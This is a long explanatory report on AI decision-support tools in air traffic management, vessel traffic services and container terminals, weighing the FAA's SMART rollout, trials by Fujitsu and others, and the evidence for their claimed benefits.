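Suppose forecasters expect thunderstorms across a busy route this afternoon. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and predicts where congestion will build up. FAA specialists in Washington review the prediction and send a recommendation, perhaps to reroute some flights, to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes it to the affected control facilities. According to Ryan, managers at each facility then decide whether to implement it. Controllers keep the aircraft apart whichever route the managers choose.

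So at least three groups of people see a recommendation before it affects a flight, and they usually have time to think. SMART is therefore very different from a tool that proposes a turn to a controller who has four minutes to act. It is less clear who may refuse a recommendation. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), says the Command Center relays the advice to controllers "for consideration", whereas Ryan says the choice belongs to the controllers' managers. This difference matters if a manager accepts a plan that a controller thinks will overload the sector.

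Part of the time saved should come from drawing bad weather more accurately. According to ABC News, the FAA currently blocks off storms as large rectangles, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely use. If a storm lies halfway along a 400-mile stretch of route and the nearest corner of its rectangle is 130 miles to one side, flying around it would make the stretch 477 miles long. Using a gap 20 miles to the side would cut that to 402 miles, saving ten minutes at 450 knots.

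But gaps move and close, so a flight that left with a plan to use one may need a new route from the en route controller at short notice. The finer plan saves fuel when the forecast is right but gives a controller some extra work when it's wrong. Finding out which happens more often would require records of both outcomes.

The FAA has said little about the techniques SMART uses. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI", according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. House Democrats have worried that it could "hallucinate safety-critical information", as language models are known to do. An optimiser doesn't invent facts in that way, but if the forecast it uses is wrong, it will still produce a plan that looks sound. Outsiders don't know which models SMART contains, so they can't tell which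 fault to look for.

### What 180 reroutes amount to

By 10 November, according to the FAA, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That totals 30 hours of flying and about 14,400 gallons over 50 days. SMART helped between three and four flights a day out of some 45,000 nationwide, or about one in 12,500.

This comparison is unfair because the tool began at three airports. Together they handle very roughly 2,000 take-offs and landings a day, which would bring the share to about one in 550. But the recommendations evidently reached traffic beyond those airports too. In the FAA's best example, ABC News reports, the system saved 42 minutes on a flight from Tampa to Dallas, and neither city is near Washington. Nobody can calculate the share of flights that SMART helped until the FAA explains which flights it counted as eligible.

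The savings per flight are believable, because eighty gallons in ten minutes is 480 gallons an hour, about what a regional jet burns and rather less than a Boeing 737. The baseline is less certain. The FAA may have compared the new route with the one the airline had filed, or with a detour its own staff had planned. Controllers and airline dispatchers often shorten a route during the flight once the weather allows, so flights might have saved some of the 30 hours anyway.

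The early savings are tiny compared with the contract. Spread evenly, $875 million over 12 years is about $10 million every 50 days, while 14,400 gallons of fuel would cost less than $60,000 even at $4 a gallon. This comparison is a poor guide to the long run, because the contract also pays for the Command Center's new backbone, passengers' time has a value too, and the first seven weeks of a 12-year programme are bound to look expensive. But it does mean the case for SMART still rests on what the FAA expects from it.

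### What the figures leave out

The most important omission is a comparison group. To learn what SMART adds, the FAA would need to know what happened to similar flights on similar days without it. The FAA could let the software produce its recommendations as usual, withhold a random half of them, and compare the delays. This would be easy to defend ethically while nobody knows whether the advice helps. It could also have introduced SMART at a few centres at a time, in random order, and used the centres still waiting as the comparison. The FAA gave up that option when it extended SMART to all 22 centres at once.

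The FAA also has not said how many recommendations people rejected. The published total of 180 reroutes could have come from 200 recommendations or from 2,000, and the two cases call for opposite remedies. If there were 200, managers accept nearly everything, either because the advice is very good or because they no longer examine it. If there were 2,000, managers reject more than nine out of ten, and the specialists in Washington are producing a lot of reading for little effect.

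A flight that takes a shorter route also uses space that other flights might have used. If each of the 180 rerouted flights saved ten minutes but delayed three others by four minutes each, the system as a whole lost time. This may not have happened, and a planning tool with a national view should be better at avoiding it than a dispatcher who sees only one airline's flights. Measuring delay across all flights in the affected airspace would show whether it did, but an average over the rerouted flights alone can't.

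The software could increase or reduce controllers' workload. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford predicted in June that it would reduce workload by dealing with congestion before departure. Fewer overloaded sectors would help controllers, but guiding more aircraft through narrow gaps between storms and handling frequent plan revisions could add to their work. The FAA could measure the effect with methods researchers already use, such as counting instructions per aircraft or asking controllers to rate their workload during a shift, but it has published no such results.

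Seven weeks of uneventful use would be weak evidence of safety. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its probability at about 3/*n*. If all 180 flights had passed without incident, the limit would be 3/180, or one in 60. Losses of separation are far rarer than that in ordinary service, so the FAA would have to look instead at more frequent signs of trouble, such as sectors that exceed their planned capacity after a reroute, or flights that need a second reroute.

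### The lawmakers' questions

Airlines were among the first to raise doubts, although their trade body, Airlines for America, had welcomed SMART in June as "an encouraging step forward". Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), citing Politico, reports that by mid-September, days before the launch, airlines still couldn't find out whether they would be able to opt out. Opting out matters because a plan that reduces total delay may still delay a particular airline's flights.

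Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reported a broader objection from other critics, that the software would not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control. They are right to the extent that better planning doesn't train controllers or replace old radar. Their objection may bear on how to spend $875 million, but it isn't an argument against better planning.

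Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district lies across the river from Washington, was sceptical at first. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that "a good conversation" with Bedford had relieved some of his worries. But a week later, he and five other members of Congress led a letter asking the FAA to pause SMART (Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause*, 2026). More than two dozen lawmakers signed it.

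The letter, dated 9 October and published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), objects to Washington as the test site because a passenger jet and a military helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. SMART doesn't separate aircraft, so the collision is not evidence for or against the software, but it explains why local representatives were alarmed. Their other complaints are more relevant to the software. They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and "several sources", whom they don't name, had told them that safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. They also cited research on automation bias, which they expected to be worse among overworked staff.

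Much of the letter consists of precise questions, and the answers would fill many of the gaps in the FAA's results. The lawmakers asked:

- whether the FAA had made a formal decision to put SMART into service, and whether it had waived or shortened any safety steps to meet the launch date
- how the models perform in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages
- what training staff received, and whether they can override a recommendation after their facility's leadership has accepted it
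- whether anyone records which recommendations people accept and which they override
- what data the FAA would track in a 90-day evaluation, who would carry it out, and what would count as success.

The question about records is probably the most useful. A log of accepted and rejected advice is easy to keep, and without one nobody can later tell whether managers checked the recommendations or simply accepted them. The lawmakers also asked whether the FAA had consulted the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, and met any duty to bargain with it. In a separate request to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, House Democrats wrote that front-line staff "apparently had little to no input" into SMART's development and had received limited training, according to ABC News, which quoted the 13 October letter.

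Shepardson (2026) reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that the lawmakers wanted answers by 19 October. They understood the 90-day evaluation to come before any national deployment. Counted from 21 September, it would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART on day 50. According to Ryan, the FAA's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The agency may have had good internal evidence by then, in which case publishing it would have been the obvious reply.

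A second letter followed on 24 November, from 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee. They had still received no "substantive information proving the system was properly validated", according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. They asked what would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed, and raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment. The FAA declined to comment to Reuters and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. The deadline for a reply was 30 November, and none seems to have become public.

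Officials have publicly defended SMART mainly by pointing to its limited role. Duffy stresses that controllers remain in charge. Bedford calls the tool "transformational" and argues that "we'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools", in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. Duffy's point is a good answer to fears that software is now directing aircraft, but a weaker one to the lawmakers, who mostly asked how the FAA had tested the advice and trained the people receiving it. A poor flow plan can still put too many aircraft into one sector, which the controller there would have to manage.

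### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures across the country for more than four hours while more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the agency's ageing telecommunications network. Duffy said SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process radar data for approach and en route controllers. ASI also denied any link between SMART and the ground stop.

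Investigators were still looking for the underlying cause that evening, so Duffy said "no possible way" before the cause was known. The FAA has since ruled out SMART because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This reasoning is persuasive because engineers can check how the systems are connected without having to judge how well SMART's models work.

The separation protects controllers from a fault in SMART, but faults elsewhere can still affect SMART. The fact sheet describes it as a cloud-based platform, and it draws on 200 data streams, so its advice will get worse when some of them stop or go stale. Staff would then have to plan without it on a day when planning is hardest. They will probably depend more on ASI's software once the company's other product becomes the Command Center's main system. Larsen's question about outages will therefore matter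 more in a few years than it does now, while everyone in the building still remembers how to do the job without the software.

### Flyways, the airline version

ASI was selling similar software to airlines well before the FAA contract. Its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, described the FAA's purchase in June as "commercially proven technology". The best-known example is Flyways, which Alaska Airlines adopted in 2021 after a six-month trial. Flyways forecasts weather, winds and congestion along each route and suggests a better one to the airline's dispatchers. In the United States, a dispatcher shares legal responsibility for a flight with its captain. The dispatcher can reject the suggestion, and air traffic control still has to approve any change to the route.

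Alaska reported that flights in the trial saved about five minutes on average, and that the airline saved 480,000 gallons of fuel. That is about 2,600 gallons a day at one medium-sized airline, nine times SMART's daily average in its first seven weeks. Some of the gap is probably because a dispatcher can act on a Flyways suggestion at once, whereas a SMART recommendation has to pass through the Command Center and a local facility. Alaska could also apply Flyways to its whole network from the start.

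However, the trial took place in 2020, when the pandemic had greatly reduced air traffic. Controllers can approve direct routes more easily when few aircraft are in the way, so the software might save less in normal traffic. The airline also reported its own results, and it too published no comparison with flights planned in the usual way.

AI that succeeds at an airline won't necessarily succeed at the FAA, because the two have different goals. An airline can request whatever suits its own flights, while the FAA has to deal with the consequences for everyone else. Someone at the agency has to set the weights in the delay formula from the first section, which determine whose flights wait, and airlines competing for the same slots will want to know those weights.

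### Towers, arrivals and forecasts elsewhere

Outside the United States, most AI in air traffic control does a narrower job than SMART. The table compares SMART with the main examples, several of which contain little or no machine learning.

| Tool | Place | Status | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | United States | Operational | 180 reroutes, each saving about 10 minutes |
| Flyways | Alaska Airlines | Operational | About 5 minutes saved per flight in a six-month trial |
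| Time-based separation | Heathrow | Operational | Delay from headwinds cut by more than half |
| Route forecasting | Maastricht | Operational | Better estimates of sector traffic |
| Aimee | Heathrow | Trial | Aim of recovering the 20 percent of landings lost in low cloud |
| Digital tower prototype | Changi, Singapore | Trial | Feasibility only |
| Speech recognition | German simulators | Research | Time spent entering instructions cut by about two thirds |

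#### Cameras that watch the runway

A digital tower uses cameras to replace or supplement the view from the windows. Since 2021, controllers in Hampshire have directed air traffic at London City Airport from a wall of screens some 80 miles from the runway. A digital tower can work without AI, which is involved only when software interprets the images.

Heathrow's control tower is 87 metres high, so low cloud can hide the runways from controllers even when visibility on the ground is good. Controllers must then rely on radar to tell when a landing aircraft has left the runway, so they leave more room between arrivals. NATS estimated that this reduces landing capacity by about 20 percent. In 2019 it began testing Aimee, an image-recognition system from the Canadian company Searidge Technologies, with 20 high-definition cameras. Aimee tracks each arrival and alerts the controller when the aircraft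 has cleared the runway.

The trial ran alongside normal operations without influencing them, so the 20 percent is what Heathrow stood to regain in low cloud, not what Aimee achieved. A live system would also have to meet a strict standard because its two possible errors have very different consequences, which an overall accuracy figure would not show. If it reports a clear runway as occupied, the next aircraft may have to abandon its landing and go around, which wastes fuel and adds to the approach controller's work. If it reports an occupied runway as clear, the controller may let an aircraft land on top of another.

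NATS and Singapore's civil aviation authority have also trialled a digital tower prototype at Changi to find out whether such a tower could handle a large, busy airport.

#### Closer gaps in a headwind

The arrival tool with the clearest operational benefit is much simpler. Controllers traditionally space landing aircraft by distance. If the gap is 4 miles and aircraft approach at 150 knots over the ground, one lands every 96 seconds, or 37.5 an hour. If a strong headwind slows them to 120 knots over the ground, one lands every 120 seconds, or 30 an hour. The 4-mile gap is no more dangerous in this wind, which breaks up the turbulent wake behind each aircraft faster.

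Time-based separation, which NATS introduced at Heathrow in 2015, keeps the time between aircraft constant instead. In the example, it would shorten the gap to 3.2 miles and restore the original rate. Software calculates the gap for each pair of aircraft from the measured wind and marks it on the approach controller's screen. The controller still decides when to turn and slow each aircraft. NATS reported that the change cut delays from headwinds by more than half.

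This evidence is stronger than the evidence for SMART, because Heathrow had years of records from windy days under the old method, and because the expected size of the effect can be worked out from the mechanism. A tool's benefit doesn't depend on how advanced its software is. The central calculation here is one division, and controllers can check it against the traffic in front of them.

#### Predicting shortcuts at Maastricht

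EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, which controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany, uses a neural network trained on past flights to predict the route each aircraft will actually take. Its supervisors need to know hours ahead how many aircraft will enter each sector. Flight plans are a poor guide because controllers regularly offer shortcuts, which can take an aircraft through a different sector from the one it filed for.

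The tool only makes forecasts, and the supervisor decides whether to open another sector or limit the traffic. Each prediction can be checked within hours, when the aircraft arrives or doesn't, so errors are easy to find. It is harder to tell how the forecasts affect delays, because a supervisor may well make the same decision for a forecast of 38 aircraft as for the 35 that actually arrive. The network may also be less accurate on the rare days when controllers stop offering shortcuts, for example because of storms or a military exercise.

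#### Software that listens

Controllers give most instructions by radio and then type or click them into the system to keep the aircraft's label and the conflict prediction up to date. Speech recognition could remove the second step. In simulator experiments at the German Aerospace Center in the 2010s, it cut the time controllers spent on these entries to about a third. Researchers have since worked on recordings from real control rooms, which are harder to transcribe because of radio noise, accents and the many ways people shorten a call sign. Some training simulators already use speech recognition to simulate the pilot, where a misheard word only means repeating the instruction.

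Errors would be more serious in a live control room. If the software attaches "descend to 24,000 feet" to the wrong call sign, the conflict tool will predict a descent for an aircraft that is staying level and miss the one that is descending. The controller would have to check each entry before accepting it, which would use up some of the time saved. Checking would still be quicker than typing, but it would catch errors only if the controller actually read each entry.

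## How is AI used to guide ships in and out of port?

Vessel traffic service (VTS) operators watch ships and talk to them by radio. AI mostly helps them watch. Companies and port authorities have tested it in waters as busy as the Singapore Strait and Tokyo Bay, but largely on past traffic or in simulators. None of them appears to have shown that it prevents collisions.

### What AI adds to the operator's desk

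An operator's main screen shows a chart covered in moving symbols. The operator also has camera pictures, radio channels, tide and weather readings, and a list of ships due to arrive or leave. Much of the work is connecting these sources, for example by noticing that the ship now calling on the radio is the one drifting towards an anchorage.

Software that combines sensor data first has to work out which radar echoes and AIS reports belong to the same ship. An echo and a reported position 150 metres apart may come from one large ship or from a ship and its tug, and a camera can show which. Singapore's Maritime and Port Authority (MPA) extended its cameras to more of the port's waters in 2025 to provide this visual confirmation, according to its annual report, *Securing Singapore's Maritime Future*. Radar and cameras matter most for vessels that don't broadcast their position, such as the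 frigate Helge Ingstad before it hit a tanker off Norway in 2018.

The software then forecasts tracks and checks whether any ships will pass close to each other. To save computing time, it compares only some of them. Alam and colleagues include every ship within twice the distance that the target ship has recently travelled, so that they also catch ships coming the other way. For a ship that covered 6 miles in the past half hour, the radius is 12 miles. But a ship that has just left its berth may have covered only 1 mile, and a 30-knot ferry can cross the resulting 2-mile radius in four minutes, so a port would probably need a minimum radius as well.

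Researchers have given less attention to groundings than to collisions. *A LARGE-SCALE AIS DATASET FROM FINNISH WATER* (Bhattacharya, Pichardo Vicencio and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies from before 2023 that applied machine learning to AIS data. It lists twelve on predicting tracks, eleven on avoiding collisions and only two on groundings. One of those two predicted where groundings happen and accounted for a little over half of the variation between areas. Such predictions could help a port decide where to put a buoy, but simple arithmetic may be better for working out whether a particular ship will clear the bottom today. For example, a ship that draws 13.6 metres and sinks another 0.8 metres when moving has 10 centimetres to spare over a 13-metre bank with 1.5 metres of tide. The result can be wrong, though, because crews type their draught into AIS by hand and sometimes forget to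 update it.

Software can also transcribe radio messages so that an operator can reread a ship's name or check what two pilots agreed. Fraunhofer CML, a German maritime research centre, has worked on this. The difficulties are similar to those in air traffic control, but ship crews also have many first languages and phrase their messages less uniformly than airline pilots do. A transcript that changed "port to port" to "starboard to starboard" would show the operator the opposite of what the pilots agreed.

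### One warning, from sensor to radio call

Suppose an inbound container ship and an outbound tanker, both travelling at 12 knots, are ten minutes from passing much too close to each other. The software has matched each ship's radar echo to its AIS report, projected both tracks and predicted that the ships will pass 200 metres apart. It puts the pair at the top of the operator's list.

The operator now has to judge whether the danger is real. The two pilots may already have agreed how to pass, in which case the tanker will turn in three minutes and the alert will disappear. Or one of the AIS positions may be out of date. The operator can check the radar and the camera, and may remember something about the ship that no sensor records, such as that its pilot sounded unsure on the last call. The operator also has to judge when to call, because an early call occupies a busy channel and distracts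 a bridge team that may have the situation under control, while a late call leaves little room to act.

An operator who decides to call a ship must also choose how strong to make the message, which can range from information about the tanker to an instruction. The International Maritime Organization's 1997 guidelines asked VTS centres to state the result they wanted and leave the course and engine orders to the ship. Software that calculates "turn right 12 degrees" therefore gives more detail than an operator would normally pass on.

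The master, or the pilot directing the ship, can decline at this point, since they may know that the engine is slow to respond or that a tug is in the way on the starboard side. They can reject advice, and a master may depart even from an instruction if obeying would endanger the ship. Either way, they should say so at once so that the operator can warn the tanker instead. This requires someone on the bridge to answer. Kim and Oh point out in *Research on the Changes of VTS Communication Following the Emerging of MASS* that if an autonomous ship had no officer there, the operator could neither ask about its intentions nor intervene by voice.

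If the operator's check, the call and the bridge team's decision each take a minute, ten minutes' warning leaves seven minutes for the manoeuvre, and five minutes' warning leaves two.

### Singapore: five extra minutes, in theory

Singapore has been automating parts of this work for about a decade. An earlier project with IBM, called SAFER, covered tasks that had relied on human observation, radio reports and data entry. According to Ship Technology, it included modules to detect when a pilot boards, spot ships in prohibited areas and predict arrivals.

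Fujitsu (2019) then tested its collision-risk software over 24 months with the help of about ten MPA officers. It used past traffic from the Singapore Strait, including collisions and near misses, and compared the software's detections with those of human operators. The software flagged risks about ten minutes before a near miss, which Fujitsu said would "theoretically" give operators about five minutes to act. It could also identify areas of growing risk up to 15 minutes ahead. SMU's *Singapore waters continue to see drop in 'major incidents'* quotes a minister who described the time gained as "up to an extra five minutes", which makes five minutes the best case rather than the typical one.

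Five minutes' warning would be valuable, but Fujitsu didn't publish a false-alarm rate. Software that flagged every pair of ships within 3 miles of each other would also catch the near misses early, but operators would soon ignore it. Replayed traffic also can't show how an operator would have responded to the warning, or whether the ship's crew would have followed the operator's advice. SMU, a university that took part in the project, says the partners also intended the software to recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the published results cover only detection.

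MPA finished this first phase of research in 2021. In March 2023 it announced a second phase to build prototypes of a new vessel traffic system. *Singapore to develop AI-enabled vessel traffic management system* (Lloyd's List, 2023) said MPA would test them in a real-time environment. Kongsberg, Tidalis and Wärtsilä completed three prototypes in July 2025, after 15 months of development. MPA's annual report says the tests used simulated scenarios and describes the new system's operation as still to come.

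Software that forecasts a ship's track has to estimate when the ship will turn. In one later demonstration, the Japanese shipping company NYK sent a ship's voyage plan directly to the prototypes, according to Shipping Australia. A forecast based on the plan involves less guesswork, as long as the ship keeps to it.

In August 2026, MPA (2026) put a different system into operation, the Integrated Port Operations Command, Control and Communications system, which combines live data on a map so that officers can spot risks and send help. MPA announced no measured benefit. In the same week, Singapore launched a confidential scheme for reporting near misses, which may reveal dangers that set off no alarm. The number of reports will be a poor measure of safety, though, because it also rises when people become more willing to report. Recorded ship tracks would give MPA a steadier count of close passes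 before and after it introduces a new tool.

### Tokyo Bay: twice the warnings, then a tenth of the false alerts

Fujitsu's work with the Japan Coast Guard is more informative because it included two trials at the same VTS centre that measured different things. Fujitsu (2020) ran the first in the centre's training simulator from December 2019 to March 2020. Six experienced controllers and instructors handled traffic modelled on past near misses, with and without the software's risk predictions. With the predictions, they warned ships about two minutes sooner on average and gave nearly twice as many warnings.

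Fujitsu took the extra warnings as a sign of prevention, but some may have been unnecessary, and Fujitsu didn't report how many. The company also said the tool helped newcomers most, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the participants as experienced.

The second trial gives some reason to suspect unnecessary warnings. The earlier software used straight-line forecasts, and Fujitsu (2021) acknowledged that these often raise false alerts where a sea route bends. If a fairway bends by 45 degrees and ships going opposite ways keep to lanes 0.4 nautical miles apart, an outbound ship's heading just before the bend points across the inbound lane. A straight-line forecast can therefore show it hitting an inbound ship in five minutes, although they will pass about 740 metres apart.

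Fujitsu changed the software to calculate how closely each ship is following the official route and to rate the risk as low if both ships are following it. In the second trial, which ran from November 2020 to September 2021, the change cut unnecessary alerts by about 90 percent. Fujitsu also checked the software against the centre's operating records and reported that the software had correctly judged about 95 percent of the high-risk events in which operators had warned or advised a ship.

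That percentage is generous because Fujitsu counted as correct eight events in which the software's risk score came close to the alert threshold but didn't pass it. The score passed the threshold in 53 of the 64 events, so if the software alerts only above the threshold, it would have caught 83 percent of them and missed 11. Lowering the threshold would catch the eight close cases but would also bring back some of the unnecessary alerts.

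Fujitsu got these figures by comparing the software's output with records of real traffic and operators' warnings, and didn't report what operators did with the software's alerts. Because those warnings were the standard, the comparison can't show whether the software would catch a danger that the operators had missed, which is the main reason to want such software. The new calculation may also be slow to detect that a helmsman has missed a turn, because the ship appears to be following the route until it has visibly left it. Fujitsu didn't say how soon the software detects this.

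After the first trial, the Coast Guard said it planned to introduce the technology. A later report from Japan's Cabinet Office lists functions to support VTS operators among those still to be put into practical use, without mentioning AI. Japan's clearest live deployment is at a shipping company. Marine Link's *MOL, IBM Japan Launch AI Platform for Vessel Operations* (2026) reports that Mitsui O.S.K. Lines began using an AI platform on 1 July in the shore centre that monitors its ships around the world. The platform combines weather, vessel and geopolitical data, and has no role in directing port traffic.

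### Alarms in South Korea, research in China

South Korea's coast guard uses simpler alarms, which alert operators when a ship leaves its route or goes too fast. In December 2020 it began making these existing alarms more accurate, starting with the VTS centre at Busan. Park reports in *Coast Guard Cheong Enhances Accuracy of Route Deviation and Speeding Vessel Alerts* that the coast guard made the change because these two causes had led to 569 accidents in five years.

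Asia Economy's *Coast Guard Headquarters Develops AI-Based Automatic Detection System for Drunk Sailing Vessels* describes a more ambitious alarm, which alerts VTS operators when a ship moves as if its skipper were drunk. The coast guard built it by analysing 551 cases of drunk sailing since 2016 and extracting 221 features of the tracks, such as zigzagging. Fishing boats also zigzag when their skippers are sober, which could cause false alarms. Suppose 1,000 vessels pass a centre each day, one of them with a drunk skipper, and the alarm catches 80 percent of drunk skippers but also goes off for 2 percent of the others. It would raise about 20 false alarms a day and find a drunk skipper on four days out of five, so about one alarm in 26 would be right. The alarm may still be worthwhile if operators respond by radioing the ship rather than sending a patrol boat.

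The coast guard also planned to merge data from ships, VTS centres, aircraft and satellites on one AI platform by 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Coast Guard Agency to Establish Marine Information Platform by 2026*. This would expand the area under surveillance from 72,000 to 315,000 square kilometres, which is too large for operators to watch without filtering the data.

China leads in research, with 54 percent of the papers that Bhattacharya and colleagues reviewed. But Chinese ports are better known for automating their terminals than for publishing results from their vessel traffic service (VTS) centres, so we can infer little from this share about which tools VTS operators there have.

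### Arriving when the berth is free

Ships often hurry to a port and then wait at anchor, partly because many ports serve them in order of arrival and many charter contracts require full speed. With just-in-time arrival, the port tells the ship when a berth, a pilot and tugs will be ready, and the ship slows down to arrive at that time. For example, a ship 240 nautical miles away would arrive in 12 hours at 20 knots. If the berth will be free in 15 hours, the ship can slow to 16 knots. Fuel use per mile rises roughly with the square of speed, so the ship would burn about 36 percent less fuel on this leg.

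The saving depends on the forecast. If the berth is free after 13 hours instead, it stands empty for two hours. The terminal bears that cost, while the shipping company keeps the fuel saving. A terminal manager may therefore prefer to have a ship waiting. The master can also refuse the proposed time, for example to arrive before a storm.

Software can help by estimating when ships will arrive and when berths will be free. Kim, Kim and colleagues developed a program for the VTS centre at Yeosu in South Korea that calculates arrival times automatically and shows them with pilot bookings and collision alarms (*VTS 관제사 의사결정 지원프로그램 개발 및 딥러닝 기법 적용*, 2018). Singapore has used a just-in-time platform since 2024, and more than 150 port users and service providers have joined it. MPA's *STRENGTHENING MARITIME COMPETITIVENESS AND OPERATIONAL EXCELLENCE* says the platform has shortened ships' time in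 port but gives no figure.

Rotterdam's port authority started earlier, in 2018, with Pronto, a platform that combines the schedules of shipping companies, agents and terminals with AI forecasts. The authority reported that waiting times fell by about 20 percent in the pilot phase. That figure comes from live port calls, but waiting times also depend on how busy the port is. As with SMART, much of the gain may come from sharing data rather than from the forecasts.

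### What 66 mariners said

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., September 2026) surveyed people recruited through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half were captains or officers of the watch, and the others included students. The survey was aimed at seafarers, so it provides little evidence about VTS operators.

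The participants imagined that they were the master of a ship and had been called to the bridge too late, when another vessel was already close by. They looked at still images of the chart and traffic display and described what they would do. They then saw the same images with the decision of a "maritime assistant" and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The first scenario was clear-cut. The second added four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. The researchers had made up the assistant's output, and it was always correct.

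Participants tended to disagree that the assistant was unreliable or deceptive, but were neutral about statements that they could trust it. Their trust was nearly the same in both scenarios and differed little with age or experience. Most said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. This is weak evidence that they judged independently, because most had already chosen the right action and the assistant agreed with them. The study did not test whether mariners would resist bad advice.

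Jirak and colleagues didn't ask which tasks people would delegate, but the written comments suggest that these mariners would hand over some of the watching and checking sooner than the choice of manoeuvre. Participants welcomed an extra tool for building a picture of the traffic, and one wanted to use the time saved to consider things the assistant couldn't know about. They worried about faulty sensors, jammed satellite signals, and encounters in which one manoeuvre leads to the next problem. One participant thought the assistant would give junior officers confidence, while others feared that junior officers would "stop thinking" or never learn to judge traffic.

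### Too many alerts, and the developers' answer

Some participants also mentioned distraction and too many alarms. Oliver Thompson makes the same complaint in *When AI adds noise, safety runs aground* (Maritime Journal, 2026). He argues that many products sold as decision support add alerts, risk scores and predicted tracks to a bridge that already has radar, charts, AIS and a busy radio. If a tool shows five medium-risk flags without ranking them, the crew has to work out which one matters just when it has the least time. Thompson is writing about ships, but a VTS operator has the same problem with many more vessels.

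He offers no measurements, and as engineering director at Marine AI, which develops such tools, he also speaks for the developers when he proposes a remedy, in which software monitors and filters information and people make the decisions. He says a tool should reduce dozens of signals to a few ranked concerns, express its uncertainty in terms a navigator can use, and remain useful when the data is poor, including by showing what it can't detect.

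Fujitsu's second trial shows how much filtering alerts could help. If a centre gets 200 alerts in a shift and ten of them matter, removing 90 percent of the other 190 leaves 29, few enough for an operator to look into properly. The share that matter rises from one in 20 to about one in three.

But Thompson's division of labour is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the filter determines what people get to decide about. The operators in Tokyo Bay had noticed all 64 dangerous events, including the 11 that the software scored below its threshold. An operator who had come to rely on a short list might not have been watching those 11. Ranking could also cause trouble if ship and shore use different software. If the bridge display puts the ferry first and the VTS display puts the tanker first, the pilot and the operator have to resolve the difference by radio while both vessels keep moving.

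## What does AI decide in a container terminal, and what have terminals found?

Just-in-time arrival can shorten the wait for a berth, but a container ship usually spends most of its time in port at the quay. How long it stays there depends on where it berths, how many quay cranes work on it, where each container goes in the yard, which vehicle takes it there, and when trucks come for the imports. Software now helps make all five decisions. Terminals have published little about how good the software's decisions are. More evidence exists on automated cranes and vehicles, but it is mixed.

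### Five linked decisions

Unloading 600 containers from a ship takes five hours if four cranes each move 30 an hour, and 6 hours 40 minutes with three. Using the fourth crane frees the berth sooner, but the ship at the next berth can't use that crane in the meantime. The fourth crane helps only if there are enough vehicles to carry its containers away and the yard cranes can stack them fast enough.

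The table shows a common division of work between software and staff. Practice varies, and a small terminal may do much of this by hand.

| Decision | What software forecasts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Berth | When ships will arrive and leave | Software recommends a place and time, and a planner approves it |
| Quay cranes | How long each ship will take to unload and load | Software recommends a number of cranes, and a planner approves it |
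| Yard slot | When each container will leave | Software assigns a slot within a planner's rules |
| Vehicle | Travel times and queues | Software sends the nearest suitable vehicle, with or without a driver |
| Truck appointment | How busy the gate and yard will be | Software offers times up to a limit that staff set |

People approve the decisions that come up a few times a day and leave the frequent ones to the software. A large terminal moves thousands of containers daily, so nobody could check the slot chosen for each one. Planners influence the yard by setting the rules and stepping in when something looks wrong.

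To reach a container, a crane must first move any stacked above it, so the choice of yard slot matters. If a terminal stacked four containers without regard to when they will leave, on average 1.9 of them would sit above one that leaves sooner. (The container on tier *k* has a 1/*k* chance of leaving before all those below it, and otherwise it is in the way, so the average is 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4.) With five tiers, the average is 2.7. Good forecasts of departure times let the software put the containers that leave first on top.

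A late ship upsets these forecasts. In *Cutting-edge AI can make port operations hum along smoothly*, Dutta, who is in charge of AI at the Dubai-based port operator DP World, says planners reassess container placements by hand after even a minor delay, while ships, trucks and cranes stand idle. Dutta recommends reinforcement learning on millions of simulated placements to reduce wasted moves. The article reports no measured reduction.

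### One berth and two ships

The simplest version of berth planning has a single berth that takes one ship at a time. If ship *i* arrives at time *aᵢ*, starts unloading at *sᵢ* and needs *pᵢ* hours, the software chooses the starting times that minimise total waiting,

Σ(*sᵢ* − *aᵢ*)

No ship can start before it arrives, so *sᵢ* ≥ *aᵢ*. For any two ships *i* and *j*, one must finish before the other starts, so either *sⱼ* ≥ *sᵢ* + *pᵢ* or *sᵢ* ≥ *sⱼ* + *pⱼ*.

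*Robust Metaheuristics under Uncertainty for Berth Allocation and Quay Crane Assignment* (Xu, Li and Luo, 2026) sets out a fuller version that minimises the ships' total time in port and adds limits for quay length, tidal windows and the safe distance between cranes.

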